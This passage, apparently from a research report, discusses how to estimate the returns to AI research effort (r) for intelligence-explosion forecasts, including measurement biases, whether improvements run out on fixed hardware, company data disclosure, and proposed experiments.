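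Even a modest overstatement can matter. The yearly comparison in Davidson's example lowers r by about a quarter, and the same reduction would take Forethought's median from 1.2 to 0.9.

Frequent measurement also doesn't address the possibility that improvements will become harder to find once compute stops growing. It corrects the estimated value of an improvement after researchers have found it, but not the estimated chance of finding it. Eth and Davidson themselves pointed out in 2025 that researchers may have been picking the easiest improvements at each new scale of compute. Josephson made the related argument that the most valuable advances depend on large amounts of compute. On fixed hardware, researchers would not reach new scales, and the remaining improvements could become scarce much faster than past data suggest. A company whose training runs kept growing could measure every week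 and still not foresee this.

### Data that could decide the question

Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) points out that the most useful figures are inside AI companies, and argues for publishing them. Davidson asks companies to publish the comparison in the second column of the table above, which means reporting how well their newest methods perform with an earlier generation's compute and how much compute the earlier methods would need to match them. One pair of numbers from each company would show whether the usual measurement exaggerates progress by 5% or by half. Results at several scales would be better, because they would show whether the gain keeps growing.

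Those figures would improve only the numerator of r. To estimate r, analysts also need to know how fast research effort grew over the same period, including staff, the compute used for experiments and the work that AI systems already do. Measuring the work done by AI is becoming more important, because if AI systems do a growing share of the research, counting only human researchers understates the growth in effort and makes r look too high.

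Experiments could test the assumptions that can't be tested with company records. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful improvements each team finds. This would show how far talent can replace experiments, which they made an assumption about when they cut r by a factor of three. A team could also test whether improvements run out at a fixed scale by keeping its training runs the same size for a year or two and recording whether each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. Such a test would be affordable at small scales, but its result might not hold for the largest models.
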